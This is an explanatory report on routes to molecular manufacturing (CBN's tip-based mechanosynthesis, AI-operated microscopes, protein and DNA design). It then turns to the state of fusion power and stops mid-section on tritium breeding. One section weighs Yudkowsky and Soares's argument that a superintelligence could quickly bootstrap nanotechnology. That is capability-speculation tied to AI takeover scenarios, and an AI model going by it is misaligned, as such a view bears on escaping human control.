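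*Mechanosynthesis*, an essay on a website about cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them), argues that Smalley's "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" objections are "design problems rather than fundamental prohibitions". That is fair for the reactions CBN has tested. Smalley's other objection, that only a very short list of reactions would work, is still unresolved. So far, CBN's reactions are limited to taking hydrogen off silicon, taking silicon off silicon, putting a pair of carbon atoms on silicon and adding a second pair to the first. None of these builds diamond, which Drexler's factory would mostly be made of. The essay reports that the company is now working on groups containing both carbon and hydrogen.

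### From nine steps to a million

If each step works 93% of the time, the chance that *n* steps all work is 0.93^n. That is 52% for nine steps, the number in the X pattern, and about 0.07%, or one in 1,400, for 100 steps. To have even odds of completing a million steps without an error, the failure rate per step would have to fall 100,000-fold, from 7% to about seven in ten million (ln 2 ÷ 1,000,000). An object made in a million steps would still be far too small to see.

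**Correcting errors.** These figures assume that every mistake is permanent. If the operator instead inspected each step and repaired 99% of the failures, only 0.07% of steps would leave a lasting error, and the chance of completing 100 steps without one would rise from 0.07% to 93%. For an even chance of completing a million steps, the operator could leave only one failure in 100,000 unrepaired. This is still demanding, but it may be easier than perfecting the reaction, and CBN already takes an image after every step.

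Some mistakes can already be repaired. In 2017, two groups used a microscope tip to put single hydrogen atoms back on silicon, which one of them called "atomic white-out". This was difficult, and the Nottingham team had tried it without success. The technique could in principle repair one of the most common failures in the May experiments, in which the tool took a hydrogen atom from the chip instead of leaving its carbon. That happened in 9 of 351 tries. Blue and colleagues also removed a stray silicon atom that an earlier step had left behind.

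Other mistakes are harder to repair. The CBN papers describe no way to remove a carbon pair that has bonded in the wrong place. If a push goes too deep and strips the hydrogen coat, the company's recipe for restoring it begins by heating the chip to 1,200 °C, which would presumably destroy anything already built there. If failures like these happened once in 10,000 steps, it would be practically impossible to build an object that takes a million steps, however good the other repairs were.

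Building with single atoms is slow because it takes repeated approaches and images. In one hydrogen removal, the tool approached four times before the reaction happened, and the operator took a new image after each approach. Even at one transfer a minute, a million transfers would take almost two years, whereas Drexler's proposed arm would need about two seconds.

The supply of tools is also limited. Each molecule carries one pair of carbon atoms, so the operator has to find a new molecule after every transfer. The molecules must be far enough apart that their images don't overlap. With one every 100 nanometres, a square centimetre would hold ten billion, and using them all would place less than a trillionth of a gram of carbon. Building anything large enough to see would require some way to reload the tools, which CBN has not shown.

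**Working in parallel.** Making many building sites is easy. For one test, CBN etched an array of silicon peaks about four micrometres apart, or roughly 60,000 per square millimetre. But peaks on one chip all move together, and Barrera and colleagues report that the chip is typically up to one degree out of line with the surface below it. Across a chip three millimetres wide, a one-degree tilt raises one edge about 50 micrometres above the other, a million times the size of the steps in which the tool approaches. Better alignment would help, but each peak would probably still need its own motor and sensor.

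### What AI could take over

AI could probably help most with designing tools. Blue and colleagues correctly predicted that a stronger bond inside the tool would make it pull silicon out. AI could search thousands of possible molecules for ones that carry other elements or fail less often.

However, the search would need better calculations than CBN's. For the tool that deposits carbon, CBN calculated that breaking the carbon–germanium bond takes 5.20 electronvolts and breaking the new carbon–silicon bond takes 5.14. By these figures, the carbon should tend to stay with the tool, but in the experiments it nearly always stayed on the chip. The calculations used small stand-in molecules, and the real outcome also depends on how the atoms move as the surfaces separate. More accurate simulation is a good task for AI, although chemists or robots would still have to make and test each promising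 molecule.

Another design problem is choosing the tool's path. CBN has so far reported only straight approaches and retreats. Moving the tool sideways during the reaction might steer the atoms towards the intended product, but there are far too many possible paths for people to try by hand.

AI systems can already do some of the microscope work. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, one built a honeycomb of 37 molecules on copper, as AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports. A vision model found the molecules, and a second model learned from rewards which voltage, current and speed moved them best. This took about 900 moves over 25 hours, and a person still had to repair the microscope's tip occasionally. The system only slid molecules across the surface, which is much easier than making chemical bonds. *Physics-Grounded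 Simulation Enables Zero-Shot Molecular and Reaction Analysis in Scanning Tunneling Microscopy* (2026) cites a deep-learning system from another group that went further, carrying out reactions at chosen single bonds in molecules on gold.

Researchers are starting to use AI to repair the tip. In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) let language models run a microscope at Boston College at 4.5 kelvins. A human expert first taught the system the usual methods and then deliberately spoiled the tip. An OpenAI model restored it in 71 minutes without help. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did the same with another tip in 116 minutes, despite a jammed microscope motor that the researchers had told it about.

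Better reasoning might fix only some of the failures. When the researchers did not mention the jam, the AI wrongly guessed that the tip had moved off the crystal. A more capable model might have identified the jam. In another run, the AI searched for 222 minutes without finding a clean area. A person then turned the sample holder by hand, and the AI finished in 29 minutes. Greater intelligence would not have helped in that run, because the software could not control the holder. The team also loaded a bent tip without telling the AI, which noticed that something was wrong but never identified the cause. The human expert could not get a fully sharp image from that tip either.

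Claude Opus 5 also applied two identical voltage pulses to the same tip. The first made the tip worse and the second made it better, because the result depended on how the atoms at the end of the tip were arranged, which the microscope could not measure. CBN's tools are molecules of known structure, so its method largely avoids this problem and should be easier to automate than an ordinary STM. But the molecules sometimes change during a scan for reasons the company does not understand.

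Independently moving peaks, reloadable tools, faster scanning and reliable operation at higher temperatures all need new hardware. AI could help design it, but people or robots would have to build it and measure how often it fails. Showing that a step fails fewer than seven times in ten million takes about four million tries without a failure. At one try a minute, that would take one microscope eight years, or a hundred microscopes about a month. AI could operate all hundred at once, but each would need its own vacuum chamber and, for most of the reactions so far, liquid helium.

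## Reaching molecular machinery through proteins and DNA

Proteins and strands of DNA assemble themselves, trillions at once, in a drop of water, whereas CBN's microscope makes bonds one at a time. Drexler favours a route in which designed proteins would build a material tougher than protein, such as a heavily cross-linked polymer, and machines made of that material would build stiffer machines.

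The Foresight Institute's *Molecular Manufacturing Architectures Report* (2023) describes six early systems that advocates see as possible starting points, including an artificial ribosome and a DNA backbone that arranges different proteins in a chosen order.

### What the ribosome shows

A bacterial ribosome adds roughly 15 to 20 amino acids a second to a growing protein and adds a wrong one about once in several thousand. At one error in 3,000, about a tenth of the copies of a protein 300 amino acids long contain a mistake. Cells tolerate this because many mistakes are harmless and other machinery destroys faulty proteins. Drexler's mature factory would need to be hundreds of billions of times more accurate.

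In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the ribosome to a universal 3D printer, at least for the building blocks of life. *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*, by a computational physicist, objects that ribosomes only read instructions and link amino acids. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the resulting proteins go on to make other materials. Some proteins help calcium and phosphorus harden into bone, and others produce lignin, the cross-linked polymer that stiffens wood.

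Bone and wood are good evidence that soft machinery can make hard materials. But cells control roughly where the mineral in bone grows, not where each atom goes, and Yudkowsky himself says that bone is full of fault lines. No known organism makes diamond, or dry machine parts as stiff as Drexler's.

Yudkowsky and Soares think this is because evolution can only take small steps that each help the organism survive. Freely rotating wheels seem to have evolved just three times, all at the molecular scale, and a half-finished manipulator arm would be useless. This is a reasonable explanation of why nature might lack such a machine even if one is possible, but it doesn't show that one is possible.

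### Folding DNA into shapes

In DNA, the base A pairs with T and C pairs with G, so strands with matching sequences stick together. DNA origami, which Paul Rothemund introduced in 2006, uses this pairing to fold a long strand into a chosen shape. As *DNA Origami and Its Applications in Synthetic Biology* explains, the long strand, or scaffold, is often a viral genome of about 7,249 bases. The designer adds more than 200 short strands called staples, which pull distant parts of the scaffold together. A chemist heats the strands in salty water, and as they cool, they fold into squares, smiling faces or hollow tetrahedra, typically up to about 100 nanometres across.

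Many copies of a DNA origami structure fold badly. In *Optimising DNA origami assembly by reducing off-target interactions*, 74.8% of the tetrahedra folded well when the scaffold's sequence had few accidental matches. With a poor sequence, the tetrahedra were too misshapen to classify reliably. *Correlation of precisely fabricated geometric characteristics of DNA-origami nanostructures* reports yields of 54–59% for four other shapes and cites 50–90% from earlier work, although researchers don't all measure yield the same way. Mohammadi‐Zerankeshi, Houston and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling the Folding Dynamics of DNA Origami Structures*, write that high yields remain difficult to achieve as structures get larger and more complex.

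Researchers still find the best conditions partly by trial and error. *Bioproduction of ∼10 knt single-stranded DNA for constructing large DNA origami structures* describes a team that varied the salt, the cooling time and the ratio of staples to scaffold, and settled on 18 hours of cooling. At the concentration that worked best for the team's triangles, one millilitre holds about 12 trillion scaffolds. Even if half failed, that would leave six trillion objects, each made of several hundred thousand atoms. In the same 18 hours, a microscope making one transfer a minute would place about a thousand pairs of carbon atoms.

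A 75% yield is a problem for machines with many parts. If ten parts each fold correctly 75% of the time, only about 6% of the machines will have ten good parts, unless the chemist removes the misfolded parts first.

DNA can also position other molecules. About a decade ago, Lewis's *Using DNA nanotechnology to position molecules with atomic precision* reported that researchers had used DNA origami to position two molecules with atomic resolution. Lewis wondered whether chemists would gain similar control over chemical synthesis the next year. DNA objects still mostly arrange molecules that chemists have made in other ways.

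Part of the reason is that proteins are soft. Diamond is several hundred times as stiff as a typical protein, and thermal jitter is inversely proportional to the square root of stiffness. If Drexler's arm were 400 times softer, its tip would shake 20 times as far, or about 0.28 nanometres instead of 0.014. That is nearly twice the displacement he allows before an error. Enzymes avoid the problem by holding the reacting molecules in a close-fitting pocket instead of at the end of a long arm, which works very well but usually only for a narrow range of molecules.

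### Designing proteins with AI

A protein made of 100 amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds, has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences. For decades designers had no reliable way to find one that folded as they wanted. *Of Revolutions and Roadblocks* describes how they built the first enzymes for new reactions. They worked out an ideal arrangement of reactive groups, then searched known proteins for one that could hold it. The resulting enzymes were so slow that researchers had to improve them by directed evolution, which means repeatedly mutating a protein and keeping the best versions.

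AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind revealed in 2020, made structure prediction far more accurate, and models such as RFdiffusion soon began generating new proteins. A designer specifies what the protein should bind or where its reactive groups should sit. A generative model proposes backbones, another program chooses amino acids to fit them, and a structure predictor discards designs that probably won't fold correctly. The laboratory orders DNA encoding the remaining designs, uses bacteria to make the proteins, and tests them.

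**Binders**, proteins that stick to a chosen target, are the easiest to design. In the 2025 paper on BindCraft, a free design program, 10% to 100% of the tested designs worked, depending on the target. Researchers once had to screen thousands of candidates.

**Enzymes** are harder to design, because they must hold a molecule while its bonds change and then release the product. Biochemists measure them by catalytic efficiency, which combines how well an enzyme captures its target with how fast it converts it. A typical natural enzyme has an efficiency of around 100,000 per molar per second. In 2008, the first enzymes designed for a test reaction called the Kemp elimination had efficiencies below 200. In 2025, researchers at the Weizmann Institute reported a computer-designed enzyme that reached 12,700, and a later version exceeded 100,000.

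*Protein design and RNA design* describes a more complicated case from the same year, in which Lauko and colleagues designed enzymes that split esters, a reaction with several steps. They used RFdiffusion to generate the proteins and a second model, PLACER, to check that the reactive groups stayed in position at each step. Their best enzyme scored about 220,000, though on an ester that splits unusually easily.

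*Computational enzyme design by catalytic motif scaffolding* aims to make good enzymes in one round of design, without large-scale screening. For two reactions, its enzymes rivalled ones that other laboratories had improved by directed evolution. But *Applications and limitations of AI tools in enzyme design* warns that many designs that computers predict will be stable still fail in the laboratory. *Bridging Algorithms and Biocatalysis* adds that designed enzymes are generally less efficient than natural ones, and that design works best for reactions researchers already understand in detail. The Kemp elimination is one of these reactions, so success with it makes progress look more general than it is. A molecular factory would need enzymes for reactions that nobody has studied.

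**Moving parts** have also improved. In 2025, a team at the University of Washington designed proteins that change shape when another molecule binds to them, which makes them release a partner up to 5,700 times faster. A molecular tool needs this ability because it has to grip its cargo firmly and then let go. Chemists in Manchester had already built a small molecular arm that picks up a cargo and sets it down at another point when they change the acidity of the solution. About 80% of the arms succeeded. But nobody has yet combined these individual movements into a machine that builds stiff parts for another machine.

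### Drexler's argument and the assembly problem

In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler argues that the difficulty of protein design held up his 1981 plan for 40 years. He says AI has removed that obstacle and will also determine how fast later generations of the technology develop. He adds that standard simulations of molecular motion can easily model the machinery needed.

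His claim about individual proteins is largely right. A British research programme trying to build materials with proteins agrees that AI has effectively solved the folding problem. But Jayapurna writes in *Universal Fabricators Programme Thesis* that nobody can yet direct trillions of proteins to organise into a large, useful solid, which he calls the Protein Assembly Problem.

The difficulty comes partly from the weak bonds that hold proteins together. At equilibrium, an arrangement with extra energy E appears e^(−E/kT) times as often as the correct one. A hydrogen bond has an energy of about 10 kilojoules per mole, or four times kT at room temperature. A wrong arrangement with one fewer hydrogen bond therefore appears almost 2% as often as the right one. Reducing this to one in 10¹⁵ would take an energy difference of about nine hydrogen bonds.

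Stronger bonds create a different problem, because parts that join in the wrong places can't separate and rejoin correctly, so the structure gets stuck before it is finished. Cells deal with both problems by using chemical energy to check and correct what they build. Jayapurna suggests using magnetic fields, light, sound or flowing liquid to loosen wrong connections while leaving the right ones intact.

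The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs the programme, which has £50 million and 11 teams, according to ARIA's *Universal Fabricators*. It aims to make hollow-core optical fibres, membranes that extract lithium, and magnets without rare-earth elements. Its preliminary targets give some idea of what specialists consider ambitious.

| Measure | Minimum target | Stretch target |
|---|---|---|
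| Largest dimension divided by smallest controlled feature | 1 million | 100 million |
| Error in the predicted shape | ±25% | ±10% |
| Roughness where protein meets mineral | Under 10 nanometres | Under 1 nanometre |
| Output per month | Over 1 gram or 10 metres | Over 1 kilogram or 10 kilometres |
| Success rate over ten runs | Over 70% | Over 90% |

One nanometre is about seven carbon–carbon bonds long, so even if the programme met every stretch target, it would be well short of placing each atom. It would, however, make large objects with much finer control than is possible today. ARIA's thesis gives no numerical target for the share of proteins that end up in the right place, because the agency does not yet know how best to measure it. In late 2026, ARIA was still looking for specialists to measure what its teams produce.

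### Could a superintelligence pass through the stages quickly?

Yudkowsky has long argued that a superintelligence could use proteins to make better molecular tools and repeat the process until it reached machinery like Drexler's. In their supplement, he and Soares write that this seems "mostly like a cognitive challenge" and that the experiments need not take very long, though they present this as their best guess. They also accept that the first smarter-than-human AIs may not be able to build every machine that is physically possible.

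Yudkowsky's best argument comes from protein folding. He says that in 2008 people told him even a superintelligence could not predict how proteins fold. He had claimed only that it could find special cases that fold predictably, and AlphaFold, which is far from superintelligent, later predicted how natural proteins fold in general. This is a success for his way of thinking. An engineer can choose molecules that behave predictably without having to understand every possible molecule.

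However, AlphaFold learned from decades of laboratory data, and no comparable collection exists for molecular machines that build non-biological materials. A superintelligence might need less data than AlphaFold did, but someone would still have to produce whatever was missing.

The physicist who criticised Yudkowsky's account of proteins had reviewed the laboratory evidence in an earlier essay, from 2023. The Nanofactory Collaboration, led by Freitas and Merkle, had hoped to sell nanofactories by 2030, but nearly all its publications were theoretical. Its only experimental team, Moriarty's group in Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond and obtained a few blurred images before switching to silicon. The theory was also unsettled. In one set of simulations, a germanium tool failed to leave its carbon on the surface four times out of five, but in a later set it succeeded every time. The physicist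 guessed that at the existing rate of research, Drexler's factories would take at least 60 years, if they ever came.

The essay was right that little had worked by 2023, but it is now partly out of date because CBN has put carbon on silicon with high yields. No one has used proteins or DNA to do the same on diamond.

Several replies said the essay had answered the wrong question, because the current pace of human research is a poor guide to what a million superintelligences could do. One commenter gave a 50% chance that some very powerful kind of nanofactory would appear, but only 5% that it would be made of diamond-like material. The physicist gave a diamond version at most a 10% chance of being possible, but was more than 95% sure that something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria was possible. Both said they were guessing. They disagreed mainly about laboratories. The physicist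 argued that human technicians would work at human speed and that an automated laboratory would take years to build, while the commenter thought one might be ready in less than a year or two.

Another commenter pointed out that machines softer than diamond would work much as cells do, with parts drifting into place, steps that often fail, and extra machinery for repair. Such a system might be extremely useful, but it would lose some of the speed and reliability that Drexler gets from stiffness. The physicist sees an advantage in softness, since enzymes hold molecules with weak forces and can easily let them go. Yudkowsky replies that a material is only as strong as its weakest links. Both points are sound, so a good early machine might combine soft grips with a stiff frame.

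### Which stages need repeated experiments

Designing a single protein needs the fewest experiments. AI can learn from a huge number of known structures, and a laboratory can test hundreds of designs at once. One round of testing is often already enough to find a binder, a protein that attaches to a chosen target, and a superintelligence could probably extend this to many enzymes.

Assembling proteins into larger structures will probably take more rounds, because small effects accumulate. The Advanced Light Source, an X-ray laboratory at Berkeley, notes that tiny errors where proteins meet can add up across a crystal. An error of 0.1 nanometres in the same direction at each of 100 joints would shift the far end by 10 nanometres. The proteins' surroundings also affect how they assemble. The Institute for Protein Design's *Protein arrays on mineral surfaces* (2019) describes proteins designed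 to bind to mica, a flat mineral. They formed wires and honeycombs partly because water crowded them together, an effect the team had not expected. Better simulations could predict some of these effects, but only after experiments had shown which simulations to trust.

The hardest stage to predict is probably the one where proteins start making materials unlike themselves. Chemical bonds break and form at this stage, so the designer needs quantum mechanics, and exact calculations are infeasible. Recording the full state of 28 electrons on a grid with ten points in each direction would take 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Chemists use approximations that work well for many molecules. But an error of 0.1 electronvolts in an energy barrier changes the predicted speed of a reaction at room temperature about 50-fold, and a difference that large can determine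 whether the intended reaction or an unwanted one happens first. AI could find better approximations, but would need measurements of unfamiliar reactions to check them.

Later machines would be stiffer and should be easier to model. But engineers would still have to test them for wear, contamination and errors, and couldn't start testing until the previous generation of machines had built them.

Because each generation depends on the last, the work has to be done in sequence. Suppose the whole route took 30 rounds of experiments, each designed from the results of the one before. If ordering DNA and making and testing proteins took three weeks a round, the route would take 90 weeks. If robots and cell-free synthesis cut each round to two days, it would take two months. The number 30 is invented, and two months is very optimistic for the whole route because the later rounds would need new instruments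 as well as new proteins.

However, the number of rounds doesn't have to grow with the complexity of the final machine. Chip designers don't simulate every electron in a processor, because they know how a standard transistor behaves. If experiments could establish a small set of molecular parts that behave just as reliably, AI could design much larger machines from them by calculation. No such set exists yet, and establishing the first one may be slow because the behaviour of proteins depends so much on their surroundings.

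## What a fusion power plant must achieve

One laboratory has already released more energy from fusion fuel than its lasers delivered. No one yet knows whether a machine can do this day after day, make its own fuel, withstand the radiation it produces and generate electricity cheaply enough to sell.

### The reaction and the Lawson condition

When a deuterium nucleus and a tritium nucleus fuse, they release 17.6 million electronvolts (MeV), over four million times as much energy as burning a carbon atom. The helium nucleus, or alpha particle, carries off 3.5 MeV and the neutron 14.1 MeV. The alpha particle has an electric charge, so it can stay in the fuel and heat it, while the uncharged neutron flies out through the wall with 80% of the energy. A power plant would have to stop the neutrons in a thick layer around the fuel and use the heat to drive a turbine.

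Because nuclei repel each other, they fuse only if they collide very fast, so the fuel must be extremely hot. At such temperatures it is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei. Physicists give its temperature in thousands of electronvolts (keV), and 1 keV is about 11.6 million degrees.

In 1955, the British engineer John Lawson worked out what a useful fusion system needs. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, extend his argument, which in simplified form has three steps:

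1. Take a cubic metre of plasma with *n* nuclei, half of each kind. Each second, n²⟨σv⟩/4 pairs fuse, where ⟨σv⟩ measures how readily nuclei fuse at a given temperature. Each reaction leaves the alpha particle's energy, ε, in the plasma.
2. The same cubic metre contains 3nT of heat, where T is the temperature. If heat leaks out over a typical time τ, the confinement time, the plasma loses 3nT/τ each second.
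3. The plasma can heat itself without outside help, or ignite, if the heating is at least as large as the loss.

Rearranging this and multiplying both sides by T gives:

n × T × τ ≥ 12T² ÷ (⟨σv⟩ × ε)

The left side is the triple product. The right side is smallest at a temperature of about 14 keV, or 160 million degrees. Wurzel and Hsu, who include the energy the plasma loses as radiation, calculate that ignition takes a triple product of at least 2.9 × 10²¹ keV s/m³. Releasing only as much energy as the fuel absorbs takes about a sixth of that.

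A plasma with half the density needs twice the confinement time, but neither density nor confinement time can make up for a temperature that is too low. Below 4.3 keV, an ordinary plasma radiates energy faster than the alpha particles supply it. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) therefore warns readers to check the temperature behind any announced triple product. For example, an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories has exceeded 10²¹, but at only 2.6 keV, so it was much further from breaking even than one would expect from the triple product alone.

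Other fuels would produce fewer neutrons but are much harder to ignite. Deuterium with helium-3 needs about 18 times the triple product, at 68 keV.

### Magnets and lasers

Magnetic confinement holds a thin plasma for seconds. Charged particles spiral along magnetic field lines, so a field that closes on itself in a ring keeps most of them away from the walls. In a tokamak, the plasma is shaped like a doughnut, and a strong electric current through it provides part of the field. A stellarator produces the whole field with twisted coils outside the plasma. The coils are harder to build, but the machine can run continuously and avoids the sudden collapses of current that can damage a tokamak.

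ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, should reach a density of 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, a temperature of 20 keV and a confinement time of 3.7 seconds. Air at sea level has about 250,000 times as many molecules in the same volume. ITER's triple product would be 7.4 × 10²¹, well above the ignition figure, but its designers don't expect ignition. These figures are for the centre of the plasma, and the rest is cooler, less dense and contaminated with other elements.

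Laser confinement uses extremely dense fuel, held together only by its own inertia. At the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California, 192 laser beams enter a gold-coated cylinder a few millimetres long, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. The cylinder's inner walls give off X-rays, which blast material off the surface of a tiny fuel capsule and drive the rest inwards. The centre becomes hot enough to fuse, and the reaction spreads outwards until the fuel flies apart. In an August 2021 shot, this took about 90 trillionths of a second. Based on Wurzel and Hsu's figures for that shot, the fuel was about 160 billion times as dense as ITER's plasma will be.

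### Three kinds of energy gain

Energy gain, or Q, is the fusion energy released divided by the energy put in. For fuel gain, the input is only the energy the fuel absorbs. For scientific gain, it is all the energy that reaches the plasma chamber or target, and most announcements of "net energy" refer to this measure. For wall-plug gain, it is the electricity the whole system draws from the grid.

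NIF's best shot, on 7 April 2025, released 8.6 megajoules (MJ) of fusion energy from 2.08 MJ of laser light, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs NIF. The lamps that power the laser take nearly 330 MJ of electricity per shot, according to the laboratory's *Power Conditioning*. The fusion energy was therefore about four times the laser energy but less than 3% of the electricity supplied to the lamps.

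| Energy put in | Amount | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Absorbed by the fuel | About 0.02 MJ | About 460 |
| Delivered by the laser | 2.08 MJ | 4.13 |
| Electricity for the laser's lamps | About 330 MJ | 0.026 |

The first row is an estimate. It assumes that 0.9% of the laser energy reached the fuel, which Wurzel and Hsu give as typical for this kind of experiment. The last row leaves out the electricity used by the rest of the building. A steam turbine might convert 40% of the 8.6 MJ of heat into electricity, giving 3.4 MJ, about 1% of what the lamps used.

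The comparison with the grid is a little unfair to laser fusion, because NIF's builders designed it for nuclear weapons research and did not need an efficient laser. Wurzel and Hsu assume that a power plant's laser would turn 10% of its electricity into light. Even at that efficiency, a 2.08 MJ pulse would take about 21 MJ of electricity, more than twice the energy the fuel released.

They also give a formula for the electricity a plant could sell, as a multiple of the electricity it feeds back into its own plasma:

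net electrical gain = e × h × (Q + 1) − 1

Here Q is the scientific gain, h is the efficiency of turning electricity into heating for the plasma, and e is the efficiency of turning heat into electricity. With typical values for a magnetic machine (h = 0.7, e = 0.4), the plant breaks even at a Q of about 2.6. With a 10%-efficient laser it breaks even at 24, and with NIF's laser at about 400. Selling a useful amount of power requires a higher Q. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that practical plants need about 20 with magnets or 100 with lasers.

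In March 2026, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory still listed its record fusion yield as 8.6 MJ. Early that year, the laser could not repeat the shot at full energy because the facility had temporarily limited it to 1.9 MJ after debris damaged its optics (Brunton, 2026, *National Ignition Facility Update*). An upgrade to 2.6 MJ, planned for 2032, should raise the yield to over 30 MJ, a gain of about 12.

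### The leading machines in late 2026

No magnetic machine has yet reached a scientific gain of 1. The Joint European Torus (JET), a tokamak in Britain, came closest in 1997. In 2023, shortly before it closed, JET released 69 MJ in one run, the most of any fusion experiment, but at a gain of only 0.37.

| Machine | Method | Scientific gain | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIF, United States | Laser | 4.13 achieved | 2025 |
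| JET, United Kingdom | Tokamak | 0.63 achieved | 1997 |
| SPARC, United States | Tokamak | Above 10 planned | Projected for 2027 |
| Pacific Fusion, United States | Magnetic compression | Above 1 planned | By 2030 |
| ITER, France | Tokamak | 10 planned | 2039 |

Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building SPARC with superconductors that work in much stronger magnetic fields than ITER's. If the plasma's pressure stays in proportion to the magnetic pressure, fusion power per cubic metre rises with the fourth power of the field. SPARC's field is 12.2 tesla and ITER's is 5.3, so SPARC could produce up to 28 times as much power from the same volume. This allows SPARC to be small enough for a company to afford.

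In August, Shankland (2026) wrote in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* that SPARC would start operating "in coming months". The first runs will only create a plasma, and the team will then gradually raise the power towards a gain of 1. According to the company, early reviewers accepted the plasma physics and worried mainly about whether anyone could build the magnets. The company has now tested 13 of the main magnets, and they behave almost identically. Shankland works for the company, but the argument is reasonable because SPARC could miss its design gain by a factor of ten and still break even.

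If SPARC succeeds, much work will remain, because it will run in short pulses and generate no electricity. Commonwealth Fusion Systems plans to build a power plant called ARC. In June, the company announced five peer-reviewed papers on ARC's physics (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2026), and in September it placed its largest order yet for the superconducting tape the magnets need.

**ITER** should release 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, but will not generate electricity either. Under the schedule it adopted in 2024, it will not start using deuterium and tritium until 2039. Wurzel and Hsu's second paper gives later dates for both ITER and SPARC than their first, so the dates in the table are probably best read as the earliest plausible ones.

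**Wendelstein 7-X** in Germany is the leading stellarator. It does not use tritium, so physicists judge it by its triple product. Wurzel and Hsu's latest figure, from 2017, is 6.2 × 10¹⁹, about 2% of what ignition needs. The machine's operators have since concentrated on longer runs, and in May 2025 they kept a high-performance plasma going for 43 seconds. A stellarator power plant would have to be much larger or use stronger magnets.

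**Other private machines** are at very different stages. Pacific Fusion crushes its fuel magnetically with huge pulses of current. It broke ground on a $1 billion test machine in New Mexico in August (Heatmap News, *Pacific Fusion Just Broke Ground on a $1 Billion Test Reactor*, 2026).

The Canadian company General Fusion squeezes a magnetised plasma mechanically. In a 2018 experiment, the squeeze took 139 millionths of a second, but the electrons lost their heat in about 50. The plasma became nearly 200 times denser, but its nuclei barely warmed, from 0.60 to 0.63 keV. According to MindLounge's *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant* (2026), the company announced in October 2026 that it had passed 1 keV. That is progress, but 1 keV is only about a fourteenth of the best temperature for ignition.

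Another company, Fuse, said in August that it had achieved the highest neutron yield of any fusion company. Proctor (2026), in *Fuse Touts 'Highest' Neutron Yield by Any Fusion Company*, reports a yield of 1.27 trillion neutrons in one shot. Even if every neutron came from deuterium-tritium fusion, the shot released less than 4 joules. NIF's best shot released about two million times as much.

According to nuclear-news' *Nuclear fusion's moment of truth* (2026), no experiment has produced more electricity than its facility uses, yet fusion start-ups raised a record $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026.

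### What remains after the plasma works

A high gain would solve the most famous problem in fusion, but a power plant must solve several others. The table separates problems of unknown physics from problems of untested engineering and economics.

| Problem | Kind | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling a plasma that heats itself | Unknown physics | High-gain runs in SPARC and ITER |
| Removing the exhaust heat | Unknown physics and untested engineering | Long runs at full power |
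| Neutron damage | Untested engineering | Years of exposure to fusion neutrons |
| Breeding tritium | Untested engineering | A complete breeding layer on a working machine |
| Maintenance by robots | Untested engineering | Replacing radioactive parts on schedule |
| Cost | Economics | Building several plants |

**The plasma must mostly heat itself.** At JET's best gain, alpha particles supplied about 11% of the plasma's heating, and the operators controlled the rest. At a gain of 10, alpha particles would supply two-thirds. Nobody has run a magnetic machine in this state, and the fast alpha particles may disturb the plasma in new ways.

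Some of the physics of ordinary tokamak plasmas is also only now becoming clear. Physicists have known since 1982 that a plasma holds its heat much better once the heating passes a certain level, but they could not reliably predict that level. In *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma*, Lee (2026) reports that a team in Lausanne published a model in November that can. If the prediction turns out wrong, SPARC's operators could run the magnets at full strength and try to break even without the improved heat retention.

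**Exhaust heat.** The energy from the alpha particles and the outside heating leaves through the edge of the plasma. In ITER, this comes to about 150 megawatts. The magnetic field guides much of it onto narrow strips at the bottom of the machine. If all 150 megawatts landed on two strips 40 metres long and 3 centimetres wide, each square metre would receive over 60 megawatts, about as much as a square metre of the Sun's surface emits. Water-cooled tungsten can withstand roughly 10 megawatts per square metre continuously.

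Operators can spread the heat by adding a gas such as neon, which radiates it in all directions before it reaches the strips. But too much neon cools the centre of the plasma and slows the fusion. Predicting the width of the strips in a power plant is partly a physics problem, because the width depends on turbulence at the edge of plasmas hotter and larger than any produced so far, while making the tungsten last for years under the resulting heat is an engineering problem.

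**Neutron damage.** A fusion neutron hits the wall with about seven times the energy of a typical neutron from a fission reactor. It knocks atoms out of place and can split helium off a nucleus. The helium collects in bubbles, which make steel swell and turn brittle. With a megawatt of neutron power on each square metre, neutrons knock each atom in a steel wall out of place about ten times a year on average.

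A wall that could withstand 50 such displacements per atom would last two and a half years if each square metre received 2 megawatts. Nobody knows the real limit, because no existing source produces enough neutrons of this energy to test steel that thoroughly. Fission reactors can displace as many atoms but generally produce much less helium in the steel. Engineers in Spain are building an accelerator, IFMIF-DONES, to supply suitable neutrons. Even then, testing steel that must last five years in a power plant will take years, unless the test can safely apply the damage faster.

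Producing 1 gigawatt of fusion power for a year takes about 1.1 × 10²⁸ reactions, which burn 56 kilograms of tritium. A plant that converted 40% of its fusion power into electricity would burn about 140 kilograms a year to sell 1 gigawatt. Tritium decays with a half-life of 12.3 years, so almost none exists in nature. The world's civil stock, mostly a by-product of Canadian nuclear reactors, is only about 25 to 30 kilograms, enough to produce 1 gigawatt of fusion power for about six months.

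A plant must therefore breed its own tritium. A blanket containing lithium would surround the plasma. When a neutron hits a lithium-6 nucleus, it produces tritium and helium, along with 4.8 MeV of extra heat. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and supplies one neutron, which leaves no spare neutrons to make up for those that escape through openings or end up in the steel. The blanket also needs beryllium or lead, which can release two neutrons when one hits them.

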